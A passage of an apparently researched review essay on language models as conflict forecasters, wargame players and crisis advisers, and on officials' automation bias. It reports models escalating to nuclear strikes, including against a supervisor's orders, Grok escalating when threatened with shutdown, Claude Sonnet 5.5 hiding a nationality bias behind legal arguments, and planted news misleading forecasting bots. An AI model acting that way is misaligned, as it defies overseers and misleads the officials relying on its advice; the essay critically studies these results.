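Without the counts, the models mostly sorted countries into dangerous and safe ones. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries with little English-language news coverage, including Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, and missed all five escalations that occurred, including one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova links this pattern to news coverage, which ranged from 0.29 English-language articles per conflict event in Myanmar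 to 63.9 in Israel.

The comparison put the language models at a disadvantage. The first test gave them only a country's name, from which no forecaster could tell a quiet month from a violent one. In the second test they received event counts, but these were older than the regression's data and left out deaths, which the models had to predict. These disadvantages do less to explain why the models' scores fell after they received the counts. The regression did not perform very well either, since its results imply that about 70% of its warnings were false.

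Asking a model to reconsider its answer doesn't solve the problem. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) tested the same two models on 310 cases from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, this time giving them detailed evidence, including forecasts from statistical models. Llama's F1 rose from 0.278 to 0.296 with general reflection. It rose to 0.379 when the program made Llama name its type of uncertainty and then gave it a matching instruction, such as to compare conflicting sources. In 12 other countries, that method scored 0.280, slightly below general reflection at 0.290.

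Escalation occurred in 65 of the 310 cases, so answering "yes" every time would give an F1 score of 0.347, higher than Llama's with or without general reflection. After calibration, Llama's Brier score was about 0.166 under every method. Assigning every case the base rate of 21% would also score 0.166, so the model's stated confidence added practically nothing to the base rate.

A weaker forecast can improve a stronger one when the two are averaged. Suppose a statistical model gives each of ten provinces a 30% chance of fighting, and fighting breaks out in three. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. A language model gives 90% to six provinces, including the three where fighting breaks out, and 10% to the other four, and scores 0.25. The average of the two forecasts scores 0.172, better than either, because the language model put all three provinces in its higher-risk group and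 averaging makes its forecasts less extreme.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out how far to move. If g is the existing forecast, f the language model's forecast and y the outcome, the best combination is g + λ(f − g), where

λ = − average of (f − g)(g − y) / average of (f − g)²

In the example, λ is 0.41, so the best forecast lies 41% of the way from the statistical model's forecast to the language model's. If the two models' disagreements were unrelated to the statistical model's errors, λ would be zero and the language model would not improve the forecast.

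The test used 4,974 past questions and four open language models without web search, the largest of which was gpt-oss-120b. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. Combining the two still improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%. On the 72 questions about conflict, the combination improved a statistical forecast's Brier score from 0.155 to 0.149, but that is too few questions for a precise estimate. On a later set of 1,173 questions of all kinds, the gain was similar in size to the main result but could have been due to chance.

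The language model's contribution roughly halved when it saw the existing forecast before giving its own, so analysts in an early-warning office should get its forecast before showing it the existing one. The model contributed most on questions that few people had forecast, which may be usual for neglected conflicts.

### Five newer models during the Iran war

Li and colleagues tested more recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5) on the Iran war of 2026, which began after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave each model news articles published before each moment, and asked 42 questions whose answers they could check.

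The score was 1 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% would give 0.50. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects, such as whether gas prices would rise, at 0.79. They did worst, at 0.67, on whether the war would spread and on political signals, the two areas that matter most to an official trying to prevent escalation.

The score is flawed because it rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who honestly answers 70% earns 0.58 on average, while one who answers 100% earns 0.70. The researchers also do not compare the models with people or with a simple rule. Many questions were about whether something dramatic was likely during a rapidly widening war, so answering "yes" every time might have scored well.

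Hindsight may also have affected the test. The researchers chose the turning points after they had happened, partly by asking people in the region which moments they remembered best. One of Claude's answers, quoted for 28 February, mentions Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's leader, which the study's timeline places on 3 March. Either the quotation is misplaced or the model received later news.

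On 27 February, the day before the strikes on Iran, all the models forecast a serious risk of war. But mediators had reported "significant progress" in talks in Geneva, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini treated the American build-up mainly as a way to gain leverage. Claude gave diplomacy a much lower chance, on the grounds that the deployment had become too large to reverse without a loss of credibility. Claude was right that day, but on 3 March, when the questions were about further countries and ground invasions, it had the lowest score of the five, 0.35. Three or four questions at a time are too few to show which model an official should trust.

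### From contest questions to crises

Contest organisers do some of the hardest work before anyone makes a forecast, by choosing an event that matters, defining it and setting a deadline. In a crisis, officials have to do this themselves, and may ask about the wrong thing. Li and colleagues asked whether Britain was likely to become "directly involved" in the war, a phrase that could mean either bombing Iran or shooting down a missile over Cyprus. Contest questions also tend to resolve within weeks or months, so bots have much less of a track record over the longer periods that mediators need to forecast.

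Rare events are a bigger problem, because contests hardly measure skill at forecasting them. If an event doesn't happen, forecasts of 2% and 0.01% get almost identical Brier scores, yet the difference between those probabilities matters enormously for a nuclear exchange. It would take about 800 separate questions to reliably tell whether events that a bot gives a 2% chance happen 2% of the time or 1%. Caps on extreme probabilities make this worse, because a bot that never goes below 1% avoids very bad scores when unlikely events happen, but its 1% could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

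Forecasters who do well in contests also do badly in some fields that are changing quickly. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that bots now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but notes that both have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one in September. A war fought with new weapons could be just as hard to forecast from past cases.

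Officials often need a conditional forecast, such as the chance of a clash if they issue a warning. According to Alexander, language models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. To study cause and effect, they are using the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Making decisions is a different task from forecasting their results, and researchers test it in simulated crises.

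Nobody gains much by fooling the forecasters in these contests, but a government that hides its preparations from a statistical model can also plant stories in the outlets that bots search. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave weight to the Geneva talks because public reports supported doing so. Whether or not anyone meant those reports to mislead, deliberately planting similar ones would mislead bots in the same way. Human analysts fall for planted stories too. Researchers could test which group is easier to deceive by giving both the same file of reports, including some false ones, and comparing how far each group's forecasts move.

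## Language models in simulated crises and negotiations

Officials may want a language model to recommend moves as well as forecast events. To see what models would recommend, researchers give a model a written description of an invented crisis, let it choose what to do, and score how far its choices escalate the conflict. As with any recommendation, there is no right answer to check the choice against. The results also depend on which moves the researchers allow and what goal they give the model.

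### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, introduced a wargame that later researchers built on. One language model played all eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. A language model then described the consequences, and the next day started from that description.

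The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings of its answers. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. Actions scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace negotiations to 60 for a nuclear attack, so 30 peace initiatives would cancel out one nuclear attack.

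All five models escalated early on and tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Escalation came in sudden jumps that the researchers could not predict. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with similar results for 12 later models. In that experiment, stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk, and models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's orders.

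It is hard to know whether that is a lot of escalation without people playing the same game. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 107 national security experts, in teams, through a fictional crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and had language models simulate the teams' responses. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices significantly. No lives depended on the experts' decisions, so the comparison shows how models differ from people in a wargame and may not hold in a real crisis.

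### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the experiment that has drawn the most attention. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

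On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words. Each option had a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A formal protest had a value of 3, a full-scale conventional assault 80, and a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450.

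The rules rewarded escalation because the side that chose the higher-valued action gained territory in proportion to the difference in value, and a large enough lead won the game. A leader who answered a conventional assault with a tactical nuclear strike would gain ground, though both armies would suffer heavier losses. Threats to destroy cities gained much less territory unless one side had already crossed the nuclear threshold.

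Accounts of the study differ on whether its best-known figure, 95%, refers to nuclear threats or nuclear use. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) has signalling in the headline but later quotes Payne on nuclear use. According to the paper, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). At least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use in the same number of games.

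The second figure may be somewhat too high. It covers every action valued at 450 or more, including two that are threats against cities, not strikes. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat without the full effects of nuclear war. If no weapon was used in those games, the true count could be as low as 17 of 21. The simulation also randomly escalated 5% to 15% of nuclear-level moves by one to three steps, so some strikes may have begun as threats. Two of the three full nuclear attacks happened this way after GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, while Gemini chose the third deliberately.

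Even on the lower count, nuclear use was very common. In more than 600 decisions, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents backed down after only four of 28 nuclear strikes. The models' announcements were also a poor guide to their dangerous moves. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced.

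In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use on one of six occasions, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. In games with a deadline, it did so on all eight. But the deadline games also used different stories. In one, the leader learned that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear first strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. The percentages for individual models are also rough, because the 21 games were spread over seven scenarios.

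### Foreign-policy advice and repeated answers

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has tested models as advisors rather than as players. It has built two benchmarks with the company Scale AI, which *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes. The first covers foreign policy in general. Researchers gave seven models 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, each with a fixed set of answers. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and models were most aggressive when they acted for the United States or Britain.

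*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the countries and, in some versions, added sentences that raised the stakes. They put each of the resulting 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and chose among five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

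The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers, compared with the 40% expected from choosing at random. Every model chose nuclear use itself in less than 2% of its answers. A model's caution in a crisis did not carry over to other subjects. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful in a crisis but refused to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models.

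Answers often changed when the researchers repeated a prompt. All five answers matched for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model gave a mix of nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. DeepSeek gave such a mix for 42% of the prompts. An official who asked DeepSeek once and was advised to make a nuclear threat could not tell from that answer that asking again might produce a non-nuclear recommendation.

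The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1, which allows a fair amount of randomness in word choice. A temperature near zero would make the answers more consistent but hide how close the model had been to recommending something else. Consistency also isn't a sign of good judgment. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, with all five matching for 72% of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

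Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to human experts, so it is not known whether 43% is worse than experts would do. Experts also disagree with each other, but one who recommended a nuclear threat and a few hours later, on the same facts, recommended a diplomatic protest would be asked to explain the change.

### What drives the escalation

League and Dawson (2026) expected the wargame in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* to end in nuclear war, but it usually didn't. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The players acted as Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list. In the first version they avoided war, though they held nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and they avoided war again, this time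 without demonstrations. Nuclear weapons were used only after the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives cause the escalation more than the models do. They ran each version only a few times, and they point out that their game differs from Payne's in at least two ways: it lets the models choose their moves freely and gives them no set goals. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying those two features separately. Their third version does suggest that models can choose a nuclear strike without a menu that offers one.

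Results for GPT-5.2, which appears in three of the experiments, also suggest that the set-up affects a model's choices. In the third, from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a country on the last move of a ten-round game, on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Only that country had nuclear weapons, a launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention deaths. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and situation 30 times.

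| Experiment | GPT-5.2's situation | Reached nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Leader, no deadline | 1 of 6 games |
| Payne | Leader, deadline | 8 of 8 games |
| Touchent, in English | Adviser expected to win, no retaliation possible | 90 of 90 answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a nuclear-armed state | under 2% of answers |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to escalate and a single question gives it only one. Still, a model's disposition alone can hardly explain why the rate for its single answers was under 2% in one set-up and 100% in another. To learn which feature of the set-up matters, researchers have to change one at a time, which they have done for only some of the proposed causes.

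*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested language models in a simple game in which two players repeatedly choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, a player's possible outcomes are attacking an opponent who does nothing, peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacks. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games of every version. Of the 80 basic games, 65% ended in war, and adding a third player raised this to 81%.

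When Chupilkin told the players that the game would last exactly ten periods, all 80 games ended in war, as game theory predicts. In the tenth period, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If war in the tenth period is certain, restraint in the ninth has no benefit, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The result makes it more believable that deadlines themselves affected GPT-5.2 in Payne's games. It also means that a model that attacks may be playing the game correctly, and that the fault lies in using such a game to represent diplomacy.

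Jensen and colleagues added sentences to the prompt saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five models.

Touchent varied only the language of the prompt. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs but 17% of Japanese ones. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. When its country was already winning, the model launched in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and 37% if told to reason in Japanese. It launched in 40% without either instruction, so the one-sentence instruction to reason in English more than doubled the rate. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every case, regardless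 of language.

Changing the country a model advised had a larger effect than the added sentences. In Jensen and colleagues' test, models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers on average when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, and some models cited China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The United States had the lowest rate in this test but was one of the two most aggressive roles in the earlier CSIS benchmark, so there's no single national bias a user could correct for.

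Informal tests with newer models found a similar effect. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in none of 32 cases when the civilians on the other side were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. It justified its answers with arguments about proportionality and the laws of war and never mentioned nationality. An official reading one such answer would see a respectable legal argument and no sign that nationality had changed the advice. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern.

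The difference that matters most for a machine advisor is whether the model leads or advises, and none of these experiments varied that alone.

A list of options that consists mostly of threats and attacks could push a model towards them. Of Payne's 30 options, 21 were escalations from the starting position. Jensen and colleagues tested this effect indirectly by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control, where their alternative was always cooperation with conditions attached. Across all subjects, only one of the 40 alternatives had any nuclear element. Most were close to an option already on the list, which suggests that the list distorts advice somewhat but doesn't cause the escalation.

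A model loses nothing if the city it is defending is destroyed, and Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Researchers can't change that, but they can vary the harm described in the prompt. Fitoussi raised the number of enemy civilians a strike would kill for each citizen it saved. Claude and GPT always refused to strike at ratios of three to one or higher, while Grok still struck in 41% of cases at 30 to one.

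In another of Fitoussi's scenarios, a minor naval incident without casualties, all five models always chose a diplomatic protest over escalation. Fitoussi then told the models that any that chose de-escalation again would be shut down that night. Grok escalated in 299 of 300 cases and kept doing so when the stated risk of war rose from 10% to 60%. The other four almost always stayed with the protest. Because models differ in whether a stated risk of war restrains them, anyone buying such a system would need to test the exact version they planned to use.

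In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame models' failure to de-escalate on their training text. They argue that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and that far fewer works discuss how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private.

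This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it. A test would require training two otherwise identical models on different collections of strategic writing. Touchent's result fits the idea, since Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on the victims, but Touchent could not inspect the training data. GPT-4-Base's behaviour in the first wargame suggests that the training that follows a model's initial training on text also matters.

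### Adding de-escalation material

If models escalate because they were trained on too little writing about restraint, giving them more of it might help. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this in the 14-day wargame, starting from the neutral scenario. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times.

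| Change to the game | Average escalation score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Instruction to write down de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | −57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |

The added reading had little effect, but telling the model to think about de-escalation before it acted had a large one and reduced nuclear attacks to zero. The reading was a very short summary, and much of it was about how to signal clearly, so a longer text on ending crises might work better.

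Elbaum and Panter's results are too limited to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model in one scenario, and escalation still rose over the 14 days in every version they plotted. The score also doesn't measure whether a nation achieved its aims, so a government that gave away its territory without a fight would score very well. If a sentence can make a model more cautious, a hawkish official or an intruder can presumably write one that makes it less cautious.

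RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a more ambitious attempt. Leo Keay gave a model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. In hundreds of simulated runs of future wars involving the United States, states tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, and that use usually stayed limited. Keay's exercises with human players gave similar results about when nuclear use was most likely. The article gives no rates and no comparison with runs that lacked the extra material, so it can't show that the material reduced escalation.

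### The critics' case

Panda and Reddie think it is a category error to treat games between models as wargames. Officials hold wargames to study how people decide under pressure, and the discussion afterwards is often the most useful part. We can learn something about models by having two of them play presidents, but very little about how a nuclear crisis between human leaders would go.

The same objection applies to machine advisors. A model playing a president acts alone and its move takes effect at once, whereas an advisor's recommendation goes to someone who can ask for the reasoning, consult other people and say no. A model that launches missiles in a game might still be useful for listing options, and one that never does might give an official false confidence. Touchent's and Jensen's tests asked for advice, but only as one choice from a fixed list, with no follow-up questions. These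 experiments also don't measure how far people defer to a machine's recommendation.

The referee is another weak point. In the first wargame, a language model decided what happened after each move. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among five ways such games can fail. If the referee describes a naval exercise as a provocation, the players will respond to it as one, even though none of them intended it that way. The paper argues that wargames can expose dangerous behaviour in a model but can't show that it is safe to use, which seems right.

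There has also never been a nuclear war between states against which to check the results. Running a game a thousand times measures a model's behavior precisely, but doesn't show whether it resembles what leaders would do or should do. League and Dawson suggest using historical crises as a partial check, but models may have learned from their training data how those crises ended. In their own Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier. Forecasting tests on past events have the same problem.

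League and Dawson still think that games between models are worth playing, because future decisions may come from teams of people and machines. A game that includes both people and AI is closer to that situation. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University, players from NATO countries faced a Russian side run by AI in an Arctic crisis. The report found that the AI could keep up pressure on the human players throughout. This is useful for training officials, but playing a convincing opponent is a different skill from giving good advice.

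### Negotiation and mediation

Some evidence suggests that language models can avoid war by talking. In another version of Chupilkin's game, players could send each other non-binding public messages. War broke out in 42.5% of these games, compared with 65% of games without messages. The models used the messages to offer reassurance and propose rules, and occasionally to announce that they intended to dominate. But both sides were language models, which may find each other's assurances more convincing than a hostile government would.

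The board game Diplomacy offers a harder test, because players must negotiate alliances with rivals who may betray them. In 2022 researchers combined a language model with a separate program for strategic reasoning, and the combined system reached human-level play. However, *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that models and people can negotiate quite differently. It also cites a study of 35 negotiation tasks in which GPT-4 did well overall but struggled with subjective judgment and with adapting its strategy. Other work it reviews found that changing the prompt could make a cooperative negotiator adversarial.

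Newer benchmarks are closer to what a foreign ministry might want, but they still don't involve real governments. *TradeWar* (2026) has models negotiate in a simplified, anonymised trade dispute and is not intended for real policy recommendations. *SoCRATES* (2026) tests models as mediators, with other models playing the people in the dispute. Human annotators checked the automatic scoring and whether the simulated people stayed in character, but no real disputants took part.

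A good score on such a test shows that a model can bring other models to an agreement. Real parties hide how much they are willing to concede, and they have to persuade an army, a parliament or a rebel movement to accept the result. The test can end once the simulated parties accept a fair compromise, but a mediator in a real war would still have to see whether the ceasefire held. A more informative test would have people with conflicting interests negotiate over something they valued, some with a machine mediator and some with a human one, and check months later which agreements had lasted.

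## Experiments on people who receive machine advice

The usual safeguard against a machine advisor's mistakes is the person who receives the advice. Suppose an advisor is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors, so that errors get through in 2% of cases. If the reviewer comes to rely on the machine and catches only 20% of its errors, they get through in 4% of cases, close to the 5% expected with no reviewer.

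Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good advice. If every such rejection leads to a wrong decision, the total share of wrong decisions is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Here e is the advisor's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w is the share of its correct advice that the reviewer rejects. If the advisor is wrong in 5% of cases, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors but rejects 5% of the correct advice will be wrong in 6.75% of cases, which is worse than accepting everything. To lower the error rate, this reviewer would have to reject less than about 3% of the correct advice. The two kinds of mistake may also do very different amounts of harm. For example, wrongly rejecting a proposed strike can do far less harm than wrongly ordering one.

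Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert (errors of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's by checking features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly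 varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. After advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot understand its limits. The evidence on experts is thin because three-quarters of the participants scored in roughly the bottom third of the scale for AI knowledge and experience.

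A high switching rate doesn't necessarily show bias, since some people switched to the right answer. In the practice rounds, the average participant correctly identified 2.65 out of five aircraft, hardly better than guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to listen to an adviser. Participants who got none right in practice switched after AI advice over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

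Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in about 8% of the cases in which the AI was wrong, compared with 18% for the survey group. Both figures adjust for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

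These figures can't simply be turned into catch rates of 92% and 82%, because they leave out errors that went uncorrected when a participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. In practice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, the cadets caught roughly 69% of the AI's errors and the public 34%. With an advisor that is wrong 5% of the time, about 1.6% of cases would then end in an error if a cadet reviewed the advice, and 3.3% if a member of the public did. Most of the gap would come from the cadets' greater skill at identifying aircraft rather than their resistance to bad advice.

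Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. That comparison is doubtful because the AI was right in only about half of the trials, so 45% of all trials would mean that people rejected around nine in ten correct recommendations. The 45% figure probably includes participants who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

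The researchers say they can't prove that military training caused the cadets' better results. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before chatbots were common. The cadets also knew more about AI, and all of them attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

### Officers who discount the machine

Identifying an aircraft in a survey involves no deaths, even hypothetical ones. Officers seem to trust machines less when the question is whether to approve a strike. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied this in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

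*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a machine. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

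The result eases the fear that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes. It is weaker evidence that they catch errors, because a general reluctance to approve machine-recommended strikes would block good and bad recommendations alike. The same reluctance could also be dangerous in a crisis, because an officer who distrusted a machine might prepare to retaliate even if it correctly reported that an apparent attack was a false alarm.

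Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, came closer to testing whether people catch a machine's errors. They had 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy watch short videos through the sights of a remote weapon. A stranger approached friendly troops, carrying, for example, a rifle in one clip and a camera in another. The cadets were allowed to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those an object-recognition program would add, and some of these labels were wrong.

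The labels, whether right or wrong, made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions. A sample of 81 could easily miss a modest effect, but the researchers' explanation that the cadets trusted what they could see for themselves is plausible. An official who receives a forecast of a rival's intentions has nothing comparable to look at, so the cadets' behavior may be a poor guide to how a foreign ministry would treat a machine's estimate that the other side is bluffing.

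According to the VCU Wilder School, Christopher Whyte ran two crisis simulations with military and policy professionals. Some participants had no AI, some had it as an aid, and some faced a crisis in which AI had authority to act on its own. Participants in the last group hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. Those with AI as an aid behaved much like people in a traditional crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Machine Problem* (2025) describes a related simulation in which US national security decision-makers also held back when they saw AI shaping events, and the effect depended on their training. Hesitation might give officials time to find an error, but it could also delay a response to a correct warning.

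Surveys of trust are an even less direct measure of whether people catch errors. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. An officer's answer may not predict what that officer would do with a wrong recommendation in a crisis.

### Explanations, time pressure and who judges first

In the Israeli study, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap between human and machine advice. According to the abstract, explanations also led participants to evaluate the machine's recommendations more thoughtfully. That would be useful if the explanations helped officers tell good recommendations from bad ones, but an explanation can also make a bad recommendation more persuasive. A better test would attach equally detailed explanations to correct and incorrect recommendations,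 then measure whether approval rose only for the correct ones.

Language models make this problem harder because they can produce a respectable argument for almost any advice, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Fitoussi's missile-battery test. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the best designs make users think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

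The evidence on time pressure is weaker. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. These rounds had tighter time limits and better-hidden aircraft, and they always came last, so haste, a harder task or tiredness could explain the increase.

Telling participants that the AI had been thoroughly tested raised switching by only 1.7 points in the same survey. The West Point cadets responded more strongly: across human and AI advisers, they switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is generally sensible, but it couldn't help the cadets because the researchers had made that adviser wrong as often as the one still in testing. An official who relies on such a label is trusting whoever did the testing.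 The label also describes the system as a whole, but an official in a crisis would want to know how likely a particular answer is to be wrong.

In both aircraft studies, participants always gave their own answer before they saw the advice. This probably protects against automation bias, since a person who has already answered "friendly" will notice when the machine's answer is "enemy". Many real users would see the machine's answer first. Neither study compared the two orders, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

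None of these experiments had officials question a language model during a crisis. The aircraft adviser gave a single answer, whereas a language model can respond to objections, and its replies might lead an official to drop a correct doubt. Because the models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark often changed their recommendations, an official could also catch some errors by asking again. A useful experiment would give officers a crisis file and advice with a few planted errors, and have half of them write down their own recommendation before reading the advice.

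### How officials read and estimate probabilities

Statistical models and forecasting bots give their advice as probabilities. Many intelligence agencies avoid numbers because they fear that "65%" sounds more scientific than it is and will encourage leaders to take risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested these fears with 407 national security officials, most of them American officers around the rank of colonel, and 3,017 people recruited online.

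In one scenario, the Islamic State was holding three American aid workers. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that, if so, a rescue was "very likely" to succeed. Others read that the chances were 65% and 80%. Among 199 officials who read this scenario, those given numbers supported the raid less, averaging 4.52 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.33 for those given words. They were also more willing to wait for further information, at 4.11 compared with 3.14.

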